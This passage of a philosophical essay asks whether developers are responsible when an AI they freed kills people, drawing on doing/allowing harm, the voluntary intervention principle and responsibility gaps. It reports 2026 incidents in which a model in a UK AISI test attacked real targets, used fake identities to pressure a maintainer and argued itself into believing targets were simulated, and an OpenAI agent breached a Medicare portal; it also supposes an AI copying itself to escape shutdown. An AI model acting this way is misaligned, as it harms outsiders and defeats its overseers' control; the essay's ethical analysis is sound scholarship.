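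So a firm that drops its own safeguards may often count as merely allowing the deaths that follow. If a government inspector had installed the same safeguards, the firm would do harm by removing them. It would be strange if the firm were freer to release a dangerous AI because it had restrained the AI voluntarily.

Gallows shows the same weakness in McMahan's account. If the person who pulls the lever owns the trap door, the man depends on the continued use of that person's property, so the account may imply that pulling the lever merely allows his death. The account has similar trouble with a driver holding a car on a slope with the footbrake. The driver provides the braking and has to keep it up, but if they lift their foot and the car rolls over somebody below, we wouldn't say that they had merely withdrawn help.

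Kamm's account of letting die suggests why McMahan's factors give the right verdict on the doctor but the wrong one on the driver. When you let someone die, she argues, they lose only life they would have had through your help at the time. That is true of the patient on the respirator, who would have died sooner if the doctor had never come. It isn't true of the person below the car, or of people killed by the firm's AI, who would have been safe from it if the firm had never existed. The restraints protected people from something the firm had made, and calling them aid would credit the firm with solving a problem it had created.

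Ownership matters in another way on Woollard's account, because removing a protection that belongs to the victim counts as doing harm. The public doesn't obviously own a firm's internal safeguards. The public would have a better claim to them if the firm had promised to keep them in return for permission to train the AI.

Other philosophers put the removal of barriers in a third category. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is morally like allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if the resources the victim needs don't belong to the agent. Timothy Hall calls it denying someone a resource, and thinks its moral status depends largely on who has a right to that resource. For both, as for Woollard, it would matter what the firm had promised. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call the category enabling. When someone enables harm, their action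 helps to explain it, but no complete causal process runs from the action to the harm. They think we must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, though less than to avoid doing it. On this view, the firm should accept more delay and lost income to keep its AI restrained than an unconnected company would have to accept to stop it.

### Asking people about carts

Barry, Lindauer and Øverland (2014), in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, tested whether ordinary people also treat enabling as a separate category. They ran three experiments, each with 240 online participants from the United States. Each participant read one of eight short stories about John and Tom, with 30 readers per story. In Push, John pushes a cart, which rolls down a hill and injures Tom. In Remove, the cart is already rolling and John takes away a rock that would have stopped it. In Stayback,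 John could put a rock in its way but doesn't. Each scenario had one version in which John knew that Tom would get hurt and could easily have acted differently, and another in which he didn't know and nobody could have expected him to.

Participants in the first experiment had to describe the story as "doing harm" or "allowing harm". The second experiment added the option "enabling harm". In the third, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

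| Story | Did John know? | Chose "doing" from two labels | Chose "doing", "allowing" or "enabling" from three | Should compensate (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Yes | 83% | 80%, 7%, 13% | 6.2 |
| Push | No | 57% | 33%, 13%, 53% | 4.9 |
| Remove | Yes | 63% | 33%, 30%, 37% | 5.9 |
| Remove | No | 20% | 13%, 23%, 63% | 2.5 |
| Stayback | Yes | 10% | 3%, 77%, 20% | 4.3 |
| Stayback | No | 7% | 3%, 80%, 17% | 2.6 |

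A fourth story, in which John puts down a rock that blocks Tom's escape, gave broadly similar results to Remove.

Barry and colleagues conclude that philosophers should work with three categories instead of two. Their case is weakest in the version of Remove that most resembles the firm's decision. When John knew what would happen, participants split almost evenly between the three labels, and only one more person chose "enabling" than "doing". When John pushed the cart without knowing about Tom, more than half chose "enabling", although philosophers treat pushing as a standard way of doing harm. Participants may have chosen labels partly according to how much they blamed him.

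Their views about compensation are more informative. When John knew, they agreed about as strongly that he should compensate Tom for removing the rock as for pushing the cart, and less strongly if he had only failed to stop it. When he didn't know, they treated removing the rock like failing to stop the cart. The firm's staff fall between the two versions, because they knew of a 10% risk but not that anyone would die. They are surely closer to the John who knew, since they too had a warning and went ahead. If these reactions are sound, the firm would owe its victims nearly as much for knowingly freeing the AI as for doing harm directly. The experiments didn't measure whether people thought John had acted permissibly, so they don't show how good a reason the firm would need.

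### Letting yourself have killed

By the time the warning signs appear, the firm has already trained the AI and freed it, and its staff now have only to switch it off. This differs from Non-Interpose, where Bob had nothing to do with the boulder.

Jason Hanna describes a closer case, Poisoner. A woman has put lethal poison that morning in a teapot from which a man drinks every afternoon, and she can still warn him. If she doesn't, she will let her earlier act become a killing, but her silence won't be a second killing. Ingmar Persson gives a related case, Spasm. A woman with her finger on the trigger of a gun feels a spasm coming on. If she doesn't suppress it, the gun will go off and kill someone, and she will have let herself kill, though not intentionally.

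The firm is more like the poisoner, because it endangered people by an earlier act and still has time to keep that act from killing anyone. If the staff switch the AI off in time, the firm will have taken a terrible risk but won't have killed anyone. Spasm would be the better comparison if the AI's behaviour counted as the firm's own, as a twitch of the finger perhaps counts as the woman's.

Hanna uses two cases to judge how serious it is to let yourself have killed. In the first, the poisoner can either warn the man or save five strangers from drowning. If failing to warn him were merely allowing harm, she should save the five, but it seems that she must warn him. In the second, five people are about to drink from the teapot, and she can reach them only along a narrow mountain road where an unconscious stranger is lying. If failing to warn them were as bad as killing them, she should run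 over the stranger, since one killing is better than five, but it seems that she must not. Letting yourself have killed therefore appears harder to justify than merely allowing a death and easier to justify than killing.

Persson doubts that anyone can defend a middle position. To explain the second comparison, we have to give special importance to what the woman does now, and he finds it mysterious why the present should matter so much. To explain the first, we have to let her care more about her own wrongs than about other people's, which he thinks has "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence".

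*Letting Climate Change* (Unruh 2021) offers a more promising explanation. It classifies these cases as allowing harm but adds a special obligation. The poisoner wronged the man by putting him at risk, so she owes him more than she owes a stranger. She should therefore save him rather than the people drowning, but the obligation doesn't permit her to kill anyone to save him. This replies to Persson's charge of self-indulgence, because she warns the man for his sake and not to keep herself blameless.

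Hanna had rejected this explanation because of cases in which nobody has been wronged yet. For example, a man who will become violent while sleepwalking should buy an expensive drug to prevent it, even if he could do more good by giving the money away. Unruh replies that we can also have obligations to people we can foresee wronging. Someone who tends to drive home drunk should book a taxi before going out, even if the fare would save a life elsewhere. For the same reason, the firm should make sure before training that it will be able to stop the AI.

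The obligation doesn't depend on having been at fault. Suppose one of the tea drinkers had labelled a jar of arsenic as sugar, and the woman had used it innocently. Once she found out, she would still have to hurry back. If a more careful firm had trained an AI that seemed safe on the best available evidence, its care might excuse the training, but not ignoring clear signs of danger later.

The firm also can't escape responsibility because its staff have changed. Unruh argues that institutions such as governments and companies can last long enough to let themselves do harm. A city council that bought faulty railway switches years ago lets itself do harm if it doesn't replace them. A pressure group that could have made the council act, but had no part in buying the switches, merely allows harm. Similarly, a new chief executive who leaves the AI running can't excuse the firm by saying that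 other people built it. The chief executive may never have personally put anyone at risk, but takes on the firm's obligation with the job. A government official who could order a shutdown and doesn't is more like the pressure group, although the official may have other duties to the public.

### Its own AI or a rival's

Suppose the firm's AI is threatening one town and a rival's is threatening five, and the firm has time to stop only one AI. Hanna's first comparison suggests that it should stop its own. Unruh extends the intuition with the case of a woman who isn't sure whether she put arsenic or sugar in the tea. She can either pour the tea away or save five strangers she knows have swallowed arsenic. It seems that she may pour the tea away even if she is only 75% certain that it is poisoned. By analogy, the firm could stop its own AI even if the rival's were more certain to kill, though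 Unruh admits that it is hard to justify giving our own actions so much weight.

In a takeover, the firm's reason for dealing with its own AI first largely disappears. The man who drinks the tea is not one of the strangers, so he can say the poisoner owes him something she doesn't owe them. But if either AI could take over the world, the same people would be the victims of both. They would want the firm to stop whichever AI was more likely to kill them. If it stopped its own mildly dangerous AI and left a much more dangerous one running, it would be protecting its record by leaving them in greater danger.

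Even so, the firm may have to give up more to stop its own AI than to stop a rival's. Suppose switching off either AI would bankrupt the firm. If the AI belonged to a rival, the firm could reasonably ask the rival, or everyone who would benefit, to share the cost. It has a much weaker claim to such help with its own AI, since other people would be paying to protect themselves from something the firm had done. Woollard, whom Unruh cites on this point, suggests that making people stop a threat they are part of doesn't put them at other people's service the way an ordinary duty to help would.

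Hanna's second comparison implies a limit on what the firm may do to stop its AI. If the firm could stop it only by blowing up a data centre with people inside, having built the AI wouldn't give the firm special permission to kill them. Saving billions of lives might justify the explosion, though saving five would not, but then anyone in a position to act would be justified, whether or not they had built the AI.

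Switching the AI off could also cost lives without being a killing. By then the AI might be running equipment that keeps hospital patients alive. McMahan's factors do suit this case, because the firm really is helping those patients and has to go on doing so. If it switches the AI off to prevent a takeover, it is like the doctor who disconnects one patient to save five. (It would be harder to say this if the hospitals had scrapped their old equipment because the firm promised not to withdraw the AI.)

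### The power to stop it

Developers already have some ability to stop their systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company tries to keep its models safe from training to release. Its *Control Room* (2026) describes a system across its research computers that lets the company halt a model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene. The output should also stop if this system itself breaks down. OpenAI built the system after an alert did not lead to the expected stop, according to *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026).

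The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to act, and in the running case nobody does. A fast off switch would make the firm's position worse, because its staff couldn't say that they had no time or that stopping the AI was too difficult, and would have to defend their choice to leave it on. Stopping can set a developer back, but developers sometimes do it anyway. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

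The firm might instead find that it can no longer switch the AI off, because the AI has used its new access to copy itself elsewhere. The staff on duty can't be at fault for failing to do something impossible, but the people who gave the AI that access may be. Unruh discusses someone who can disable, in advance, the button that would let her undo a harmful act. Such cases are often unclear because it can be hard to tell whether she ought to press the button when the time comes, but the firm clearly should switch off an AI that is about to kill everyone. Unruh reasons that if we should reverse a wrong decision when we can, it seems equally plausible that we shouldn't make ourselves unable to reverse it. So managers who lift the restraints without checking that the off switch will still work can't use its later failure as an excuse.

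## Does the AI's own decision to kill relieve its developers?

The firm's managers can also argue that the AI itself chose to kill people and that nobody at the firm had asked it to. Bob's boulder went wherever the slope took it, whereas the AI considered its options. If a man buys a kitchen knife and stabs his neighbour, we blame him and not the shopkeeper. The managers can say that they too supplied something and that someone else did the killing, although in their case the AI they supplied was also the killer.

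### When a second person takes over

In *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré stated a rule that could help the managers. Bazargan-Forward (2016) quotes it in *Accountability and Intervening Agency* as the voluntary intervention principle. A second person's intervention normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility if it is "free, deliberate and informed", the two are not acting together, and the second person intends the harm or recklessly risks it.

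In Hart and Honoré's best-known example, a man drops a lit cigarette into dry bracken. If a breeze fans the flames and a wood burns down, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to go out when a stranger pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it.

Each condition excludes certain cases. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint doesn't act freely, so the robber is still responsible for the theft. Someone who jumps away from an explosion and knocks over a child hasn't acted deliberately. A nurse who gives an injection without knowing that somebody has swapped the drug for poison isn't informed. Two burglars who planned a break-in together can't each blame the other. And a surgeon who makes an honest mistake while treating a stab wound doesn't relieve the attacker of responsibility, because the surgeon neither wanted the patient to die nor took a reckless risk. *How to Be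 Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg 2023) quotes the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who added that the second person must be old enough and of sound mind, and must not be acting under pressure that the first person created.

Even where the rule applies, the first person may still be guilty of a crime. *Accomplice Liability* (Capps, 2020) describes a case in which Alice pays Peter to take Violet's wallet while she distracts Violet. On the usual understanding of American common law, Alice did not commit the theft herself, because Peter's voluntary act came between her plan and Violet's loss, but she is guilty of theft as his accomplice. If Peter had programmed a drone to take the wallet, he would have committed the theft himself, because a drone doesn't act voluntarily.

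If the firm's AI is more like Peter than like the drone, the managers might escape responsibility in both ways, because someone else committed the killings and the managers may not qualify as accomplices. As Capps explains, Missouri requires an accomplice to have meant to promote the crime, and Washington requires them to have known that their act would promote it. The managers didn't want the killings and didn't know they would happen, since they thought the chance was only 10%. It would be surprising if people could gamble with everyone's life and have so little to answer for, which is a reason to ask what supports the rule.

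### Why should a free choice matter?

Sanford Kadish, an American scholar of criminal law, traced the rule to our belief that natural events have causes but a voluntary choice starts with the person who makes it. I can give you a reason to steal, but I can't make you steal the way a spark makes gas explode. Saying that I caused your theft would seem to deny that it was up to you. Kadish called this "an ingrained view of the world", though he admitted that its origin is "a bit mysterious". Bazargan-Forward, borrowing a phrase from Samuel Scheffler, calls the idea that another person's choice lessens our responsibility "an intuition in search of a foundation".

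Hart and Honoré looked for that foundation in the theory that people themselves, and not just earlier events, cause their actions. Michael Moore, one of the rule's most persistent critics, argued that the theory can't provide it, because a choice can be free and still have causes, which may include what somebody else did. Blomberg similarly argues that if nobody could cause anyone else's free acts, it would be hard to make sense of asking a stranger for directions and getting an answer. Blomberg also imagines that Stringer poisons a man's food and that Omar, who has the antidote, must decide whether to use it. Omar's choice determines whether the man dies, but if Omar withholds the antidote, the poison is still a cause of death.

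Bazargan-Forward avoids the dispute about causation. Whether or not your act counts as a cause of a harm, you had a reason not to do it if the harm wouldn't have happened without it and you were in a position to know that it made the harm significantly more likely. The firm's staff had that reason, because they knew from their own estimate what might happen.

A more modest defence of the rule is based on probability. If the first person's act raises the chance of the second person's act by n₁%, and the second person's act raises the chance of harm by n₂%, then the first person imposes a risk of n₁% × n₂%, which is smaller than n₂%. For example, the firm's staff might have thought there was a 20% chance that their AI would try to take over and a 50% chance that it would succeed if it tried. Training it would then impose a 10% risk, which is less than the 50% risk the AI would impose by trying.

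This doesn't help the managers much, because the 10% already accounts for the chance that the AI will never try. They can't cite the AI's choice as a reason to reduce it again.

The first person's act can also be riskier than the second person's. In an example from Bazargan-Forward, the first person's act has a 95% chance of leading a third person to do something that in turn has a 95% chance of causing harm. It also has a 5% chance of leading a second person to do the same kind of thing, but with only a 5% chance of causing harm. The first person's act therefore carries a 90.25% risk of harm through the third person and a 0.25% risk through the second (the paper misprints the latter as 0.0025%), while the second person's act carries a 5% risk.

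Something similar could happen if a firm released many copies of an AI. If 200 copies each tried to take over, and each independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 87%, so the firm would have created a much greater risk than any single copy did.

### Further back in the chain

Distance might explain the rule if probability doesn't. Adam Hosein has proposed that people are less responsible for a harm the further back they are in the causal chain, and that the reduction depends on how many agents come between them and the harm and how free those agents are. Helen Frowe disagrees. Their disagreement is about civilians who contribute to an unjust war, but it applies to other cases too.

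In one of Frowe's examples, ten people find a tiny fire in a house, know the owner is trapped inside, and decide to make the fire bigger. In one version, they pass logs along a line, and the last person throws them on the fire. In another, they stand in a circle and all throw logs. Hosein's proposal implies that the first person in the line is less responsible than the last. But it is hard to believe that people could reduce what they owe the owner by standing in a line instead of a circle.

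Someone could reply that the ten are carrying out a shared plan, and that a second person's choice affects the first person's responsibility only when they act separately. Frowe answers with the case of a man who tells the Nazi authorities where a Jewish woman is hiding. He takes no part in the raid, and many officials have to make decisions between his report and her death, but he seems no less responsible for her death.

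Frowe suspects that we excuse people far back in a chain because we assume they didn't know where it would lead. A shop assistant who sells a gun usually doesn't know that the buyer will use it in a robbery, unlike a friend who lends a gun for that purpose. But adding people doesn't always make an outcome harder to predict. Four runners are more likely to get a baton to the end of a long relay race than one runner carrying it alone.

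If Frowe is right, the shopkeeper who sold the knife is innocent because he had no reason to expect a stabbing, not because his customer had free will. The firm's managers did have reason to expect deaths. Hosein's proposal may not help them much either. He accepts that someone who lends a gun to a man who has announced a murder doesn't escape responsibility just by being one step removed, and the firm is also one step removed, with only the AI between it and the deaths.

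Blomberg's main example tests the rule in a case where one person wants another to kill. Stringer wants Mouzone dead, and he knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Omar thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells him the truth, believing there is an 80% chance that Omar will kill Mouzone in revenge. Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone and shoots him. We can compare this with a case in which Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, with the same 80% chance of killing him.

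Blomberg knows of no legal system that would punish Stringer for telling Omar the truth, but thinks Stringer can be as morally blameworthy for the killing as if he had fired the gun. Whether he speaks or pulls a trigger, the result is then out of his direct control, but he intends Mouzone's death, foresees roughly how it will happen, and brings it about in that way. If Stringer had lied to Omar about who the murderer was, most people would readily blame him for what Omar did, yet he could predict the effect of the truth just as well.

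Blomberg, like Michael Zimmerman and others before, rejects the assumption that each wrong comes with a fixed amount of blame to be divided among the people responsible. Without that assumption, Omar's guilt need not reduce Stringer's. For example, if two assassins fire at the same moment and each bullet is fatal, both are fully guilty of murder.

Another objection is that Stringer has less control over Omar than over a gun, since Omar might spot a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. Blomberg replies that a murderer who used a machine so delicate that a small change could have stopped it would still be responsible if it worked as planned. Responsibility depends on whether the murderer could foresee how the machine would work.

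Unlike Stringer, the firm's staff hoped their AI wouldn't kill anyone. Blomberg thinks it plausible that people can also be responsible for another's free wrongdoing when they bring it about recklessly, though they are then not fully to blame. That seems right for the firm. But its staff are less to blame because they didn't intend the deaths, and this would reduce their blame just as much if they had built an unsafe dam, which makes no choices.

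Like Foot, Blomberg allows that "kill" may not fit when another agent's intentional act comes between a person's conduct and a death, but the managers could still be responsible for the killing.

### The employee and the vandal

Bazargan-Forward considers cases in which one person enables another to cause harm, and asks how the first person's involvement affects the second person's guilt. In Race, someone lends a car to a friend, knowing that she wants it for an illegal street race, and she hits a pedestrian. In Bulldozer 1, a builder's employee carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a ride and damages property. The lender knows what the friend is planning, while the employee merely should have known what might happen.

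The vandal wrongs the owners of the property, and Bazargan-Forward argues that she also wrongs the employee. If he remembered the keys and saw her on a security camera walking up to the bulldozer, whether his mistake contributed to a theft would be up to her. By driving off, she uses his mistake for a purpose he rejects and makes him owe compensation for the result. He has no similar power over her, because he couldn't make her take the opportunity he gave her. So, other things being equal, the vandal has committed two wrongs and the employee one.

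The vandal's act doesn't cancel the employee's wrong. If the vandal gets away, the owners can still demand compensation from the employee. Bazargan-Forward compares the case with Bulldozer 2, where the employee forgets the parking brake and a gale pushes the bulldozer into something. In both cases, the employee's carelessness led to damage and he has to answer for it. The difference is that in the first case the vandal also wronged the employee. Bazargan-Forward leaves open whether a second person's choice makes the first person's conduct less bad.

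If an AI can wrong people at all, one that took over would, on this account, wrong its developers as well as everyone else, because it would make their work part of a massacre they never wanted. It is hard to feel much sympathy for them, and another of Bazargan-Forward's cases may explain why. A reckless man throws his unwanted gun collection out of his car in a high-crime neighbourhood, and a criminal picks up one of the guns and commits a murder. Bazargan-Forward thinks the murderer wrongs the gun's former owner, but that it would be hypocritical for the owner to complain. The firm's managers would be in much the same position, since they chose to take a 10% chance with everyone's life.

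Developers could still be liable to compensate the victims even if nobody survived to collect. Bazargan-Forward considers a gun seller who suspects that a customer means to commit a crime. The customer kills a bystander who has no estate and no friends with a claim to compensation. The seller avoids paying only by luck, and would have owed compensation if anyone had been able to claim it. Before a takeover, the same kind of responsibility could justify making the firm bear more of the cost of prevention than others, for instance through a court order to pay for safeguards or suspend its work.

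### Could an AI meet the conditions?

Hart and Honoré wrote about intervention by a second *person*. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves hold that agency requires consciousness, and they liken machines to the weather. If they are right and the firm's AI has no experiences, no agent intervened between the firm and the deaths.

Christian List disagrees. In his view, something is an agent if it represents the world, has goals, and acts in ways that tend to achieve those goals given how it represents the world. Companies and governments can do this without feeling anything, and so could an AI. List thinks such agents can even be responsible for what they do if they face morally significant choices, can make judgements about their options, and control which option they take.

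List's view makes sense of the way we blame a company as well as its staff, and it doesn't require us to settle whether an AI is conscious. But to relieve the managers, the AI has to be not just an agent but the sort of agent that can take over the responsibility. A fox in a henhouse also has goals and some idea of how to achieve them, but the farmhand who left the gate open is still responsible.

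Beckers's definition of responsibility in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) has three conditions: the agent had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided being responsible by acting differently. Beckers counts a current AI system as controlling any action that results from the correct operation of its program. An AI that knowingly killed people could easily satisfy this definition. But Beckers distinguishes responsibility in this sense from blame, and correct operation is a much weaker condition than acting freely in Hart and Honoré's sense, since a bank clerk who opens a safe at gunpoint is operating correctly but not acting freely.

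The AI in the running case easily satisfies some of Hart and Honoré's conditions. It acted deliberately, since it made a plan and followed it. It intended the deaths, or at least accepted them in order to reach its goal. It was working against the firm, and nobody was threatening it. Whether it acted freely in a deeper sense depends partly on how much it matters that training gave it its goals.

It is harder to say whether such an AI would be informed. A case from July 2026 shows why. In its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, describes 122 runs in which seven AI models tried to solve a security puzzle on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, models went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, Mythos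 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the person in charge into approving it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

AISI could not be certain when the model understood that its actions were real. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often used bad arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

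A human who behaved like this would probably count as informed, because we don't excuse people who talk themselves into a convenient belief when they know better. It is less clear that an AI's answer to a question reflects what it knew when it acted. The answer may show only that the AI could have worked out the truth. The managers would then have trouble showing that their AI was informed as their defence requires. They would also have to argue in public that their product knew exactly what it was doing to people.

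### A tool, a person or something in between

The managers have trouble escaping responsibility whether or not the AI is an agent. If it isn't, nobody intervened, and the AI was like the breeze in the bracken or the gale in Bulldozer 2. If it is a fully responsible agent, the voluntary intervention principle may apply, but the managers still have to answer for recklessly creating the risk.

The law of compensation covers people who carelessly let someone else do harm. In an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out and left the door unlocked, and a thief stole some jewellery. The thief acted freely and knew what he was doing, but the decorator had to pay because the risk of theft was the reason he should have locked the door. If your conduct is careless because someone else might do wrong, you are still liable when someone does. Training the firm's AI is reckless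 because the AI might choose to kill people, so the same principle would apply to its developers.

The AI may also be something in between, an agent that makes decisions but can't be held fully responsible for them. English law has long dealt with intermediaries like this. When someone uses a small child or a deceived adult to commit a crime, the law treats the intermediary as an innocent agent and the person behind them as the one who committed it. In an 1840 case, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse poison and said it was medicine. The nurse decided the baby didn't need it and left it on the mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old son found it. He gave it to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder, even though she hadn't planned for the boy to be involved.

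That mother's case shows that an unexpected choice by an agent who isn't responsible need not break the chain of causation. But because she intended the death, it doesn't show that the firm committed murder. Where no one intends harm, the legal question is whether someone was careless. English parents don't automatically have to pay for harm their child causes, but they may have to if they carelessly let the child use an air rifle.

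The keepers of dangerous animals face a stricter rule and must pay for the harm the animals do even if they were careful. In 1957, an English court held a circus liable after one of its elephants, frightened by a small dog, knocked down a booth and injured the people inside. The elephant was tame and the circus had not been careless. The judge remarked that if a man found an escaped tiger on his bed and had a heart attack, it would not matter that the tiger was friendly.

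An advanced AI, unlike a child or an elephant, may understand the world better than its developers do, but intelligence alone doesn't shift responsibility onto it. An adult who uses a child to kill is still responsible, because the child can't yet appreciate why killing is wrong or answer for having done it. A highly intelligent AI could lack the same abilities. Developers also aren't less responsible because their AI is more capable than they are, just as a keeper isn't less responsible for a tiger because it is stronger.

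According to Blomberg, German law has a doctrine of "the perpetrator behind the perpetrator", which lets courts convict both the person who kills and the person behind them of the same murder. If Omar killed Mouzone because of Stringer's lie, a German court could treat both Omar and Stringer as the killer. A similar approach to AI would let us hold the AI responsible for the deaths without reducing the firm's responsibility.

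### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers worry that an AI could do something terrible for which nobody is responsible. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes such "responsibility gaps" as one danger of AIs that take reckless risks. The term comes from Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that the makers of a machine that learns may not be responsible for what it does. We hold people responsible for what they can foresee and control. Once a machine changes its behaviour through experience, its makers may be unable to foresee or control it, and the machine isn't a fit target for blame.

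Robert Sparrow illustrated the problem with an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets, and the commander who deployed it didn't choose these targets. Punishing the machine seems pointless if it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because someone must be answerable for each death in war. His argument doesn't excuse the firm for releasing its AI, and if it applies to that AI at all, it is a reason not to release it.

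*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* gives the usual reply to Matthias, which is that designers who cite a system's complexity as an excuse knew about that complexity when they went ahead. If someone fires a gun into a dark wood, we blame them for firing without knowing who will be hit. Blame is even easier to assign in the running case, because the staff had identified the danger and quantified it.

However, this reply fills only part of the gap. It makes the staff responsible for a reckless gamble, and people may feel that the deliberate killing of billions calls for more blame. John Danaher has warned that people who want to punish someone for what a machine did may not find anyone who deserves it. But if the AI is not an agent, there was no deliberate killing for anyone to take the blame for. People recklessly caused an enormous disaster, and we already know how to blame people for that.

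The gap is more serious for a careful firm. Suppose a firm had excellent evidence that its AI was safe, outside experts agreed, and the AI took over anyway. Perhaps nobody would then be to blame. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that this need not be troubling. Engineers build bridges to agreed standards, and if a bridge that meets them collapses in a freak storm, there may be no one to blame. But this argument works only if the standard was acceptable, and nobody would accept a bridge with a 10% chance of collapsing, let alone an AI with the same chance of a takeover that endangers everyone.

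Even where nobody is to blame, someone can owe compensation, as the circus did. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or someone has accepted liability for what they do. Survivors of a smaller disaster would then know whom to ask for compensation. Compensation would mean little after a takeover, so regulators would have to insist on the liability agreement, and on proof that the firm could honour it, before the firm went ahead.

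### Whom did people blame in 2026?

After the July test, nobody involved suggested that Mythos 5's choices relieved the humans of responsibility. UK AISI pointed to the model's persistence in pursuing its task, but also said that the institute's own decisions had partly enabled the behaviour. It had given the models internet access, hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the puzzle look impossible to solve by the intended route. In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) added that alignment failures had also contributed, meaning that the model hadn't reliably acted as intended or kept within its limits.

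Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines what the incident revealed about the company's own model, though Anthropic might have been tempted to blame AISI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards and that AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

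The voluntary intervention principle wouldn't have moved responsibility from Anthropic to AISI in any case. AISI's staff are people, and they opened the internet connection freely and deliberately. But they weren't fully informed, because they didn't expect the model to use it against strangers, and they didn't want it to. They also weren't acting independently, since AISI could switch off the safeguards only because it was a trusted testing partner.

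In another case from 2026, an OpenAI agent got past the access controls on a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and obtained non-public government data, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been taken at that stage.

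Albanese directed his anger at OpenAI. He told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by how late the company had disclosed the breach (Hollingworth 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). OpenAI would have sounded absurd telling him to take it up with the agent. But much of his complaint was about the delay, which was the company's own doing, whoever was responsible for the break-in. So his reaction doesn't tell us whether he would have held OpenAI responsible for the break-in just as if its employees had carried it out.

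## Does it matter that the developers made the agent who kills?

The shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife didn't make the customer who misuses it, and Stringer didn't make Omar. The customer and Omar already had their own characters and aims. The firm's AI had neither until the firm trained it, so the managers can't easily treat what it did as the act of a stranger.

Still, parents bring agents into the world without being responsible for everything those agents do. Theologians have long asked whether the same is true of God, and philosophers of free will have imagined goddesses and neuroscientists who deliberately create people. The people who began these debates weren't thinking about AI developers, so most conclusions about the firm are again applications of their arguments to a new case.

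### A murderer's parents

If a grown man murders his neighbour, hardly anyone would say that his parents killed the neighbour, although the neighbour would be alive if they had never had a son. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a test on which people do harm, rather than merely allow it, if the harm wouldn't have happened had they never existed. By that test, the parents killed the neighbour. In an example from Shelly Kagan, a king's younger brother squanders his inheritance and begs for food, the king refuses, and the brother starves. The king only let his brother die, but the test counts him as a killer too, because if he had never been born, his brother would have inherited the throne and lived. To show that the firm killed people, its critics therefore need to show more than that the AI wouldn't have existed without it.

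Several things excuse the murderer's parents. They had limited control over how he turned out, since they didn't choose his genes, and school, friends and luck shaped him too. They presumably raised him in good faith. And he has had decades to think about his upbringing and keep or reject what it gave him, so by forty he can be held responsible for his own actions.

When some of these features are missing, we are less forgiving. In 2024, separate Michigan juries convicted Jennifer and James Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter over the deaths of four students whom their fifteen-year-old son had shot at his school. A court had already sentenced the son to life in prison for murder, so his guilt didn't rule out theirs. Prosecutors argued that the couple had given a troubled boy access to a gun and ignored signs of what he might do, not that they had produced a killer. Those failings are more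 like the firm's later decisions to lift the restraints and leave the AI running than like its decision to train the AI.

The firm can also claim limited control, and perhaps good faith if its staff honestly tried to make the AI safe. It can less easily claim that its AI was mature, because the AI went from training to wide access within months and experience has not shown us an age at which AIs can govern themselves.

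The biggest difference between the firm and ordinary parents is the risk they run. In most countries the chance that a newborn will one day murder somebody is under 1%, and most murderers kill one person. A 10% chance of killing about 8 billion people amounts to 800 million deaths in expectation. Suppose a clinic told a couple that one of their embryos had a 10% chance of growing into a man who would kill everyone on Earth, and they chose it over the others because it was likely to be musical. They raise him lovingly, and at forty he kills everyone. We might hesitate to say that the couple killed everyone, because he was a grown man and the decision was his, but we wouldn't excuse them because he was an adult. Our leniency with ordinary parents depends largely on the risk being so small, which it isn't for the firm.

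### Breeding a destructive species

Some philosophers think we are too lenient even with ordinary parents. David Benatar (2015), in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, argued that we have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes vast amounts of harm, and that human beings are such a species. The duty holds unless there is a good enough reason to act otherwise, and Benatar thinks there very rarely is. His evidence of the harm humans cause ranges from genocide to the slaughter of more than 63 billion land animals each year.

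According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this duty doesn't permit anyone to kill existing members of the species or to stop others from having children. It applies even if some members are harmless, because a new member only has to be likely to do serious harm. Benatar supports the duty by arguing that almost everyone would condemn people who bred a non-human animal as destructive as humans.

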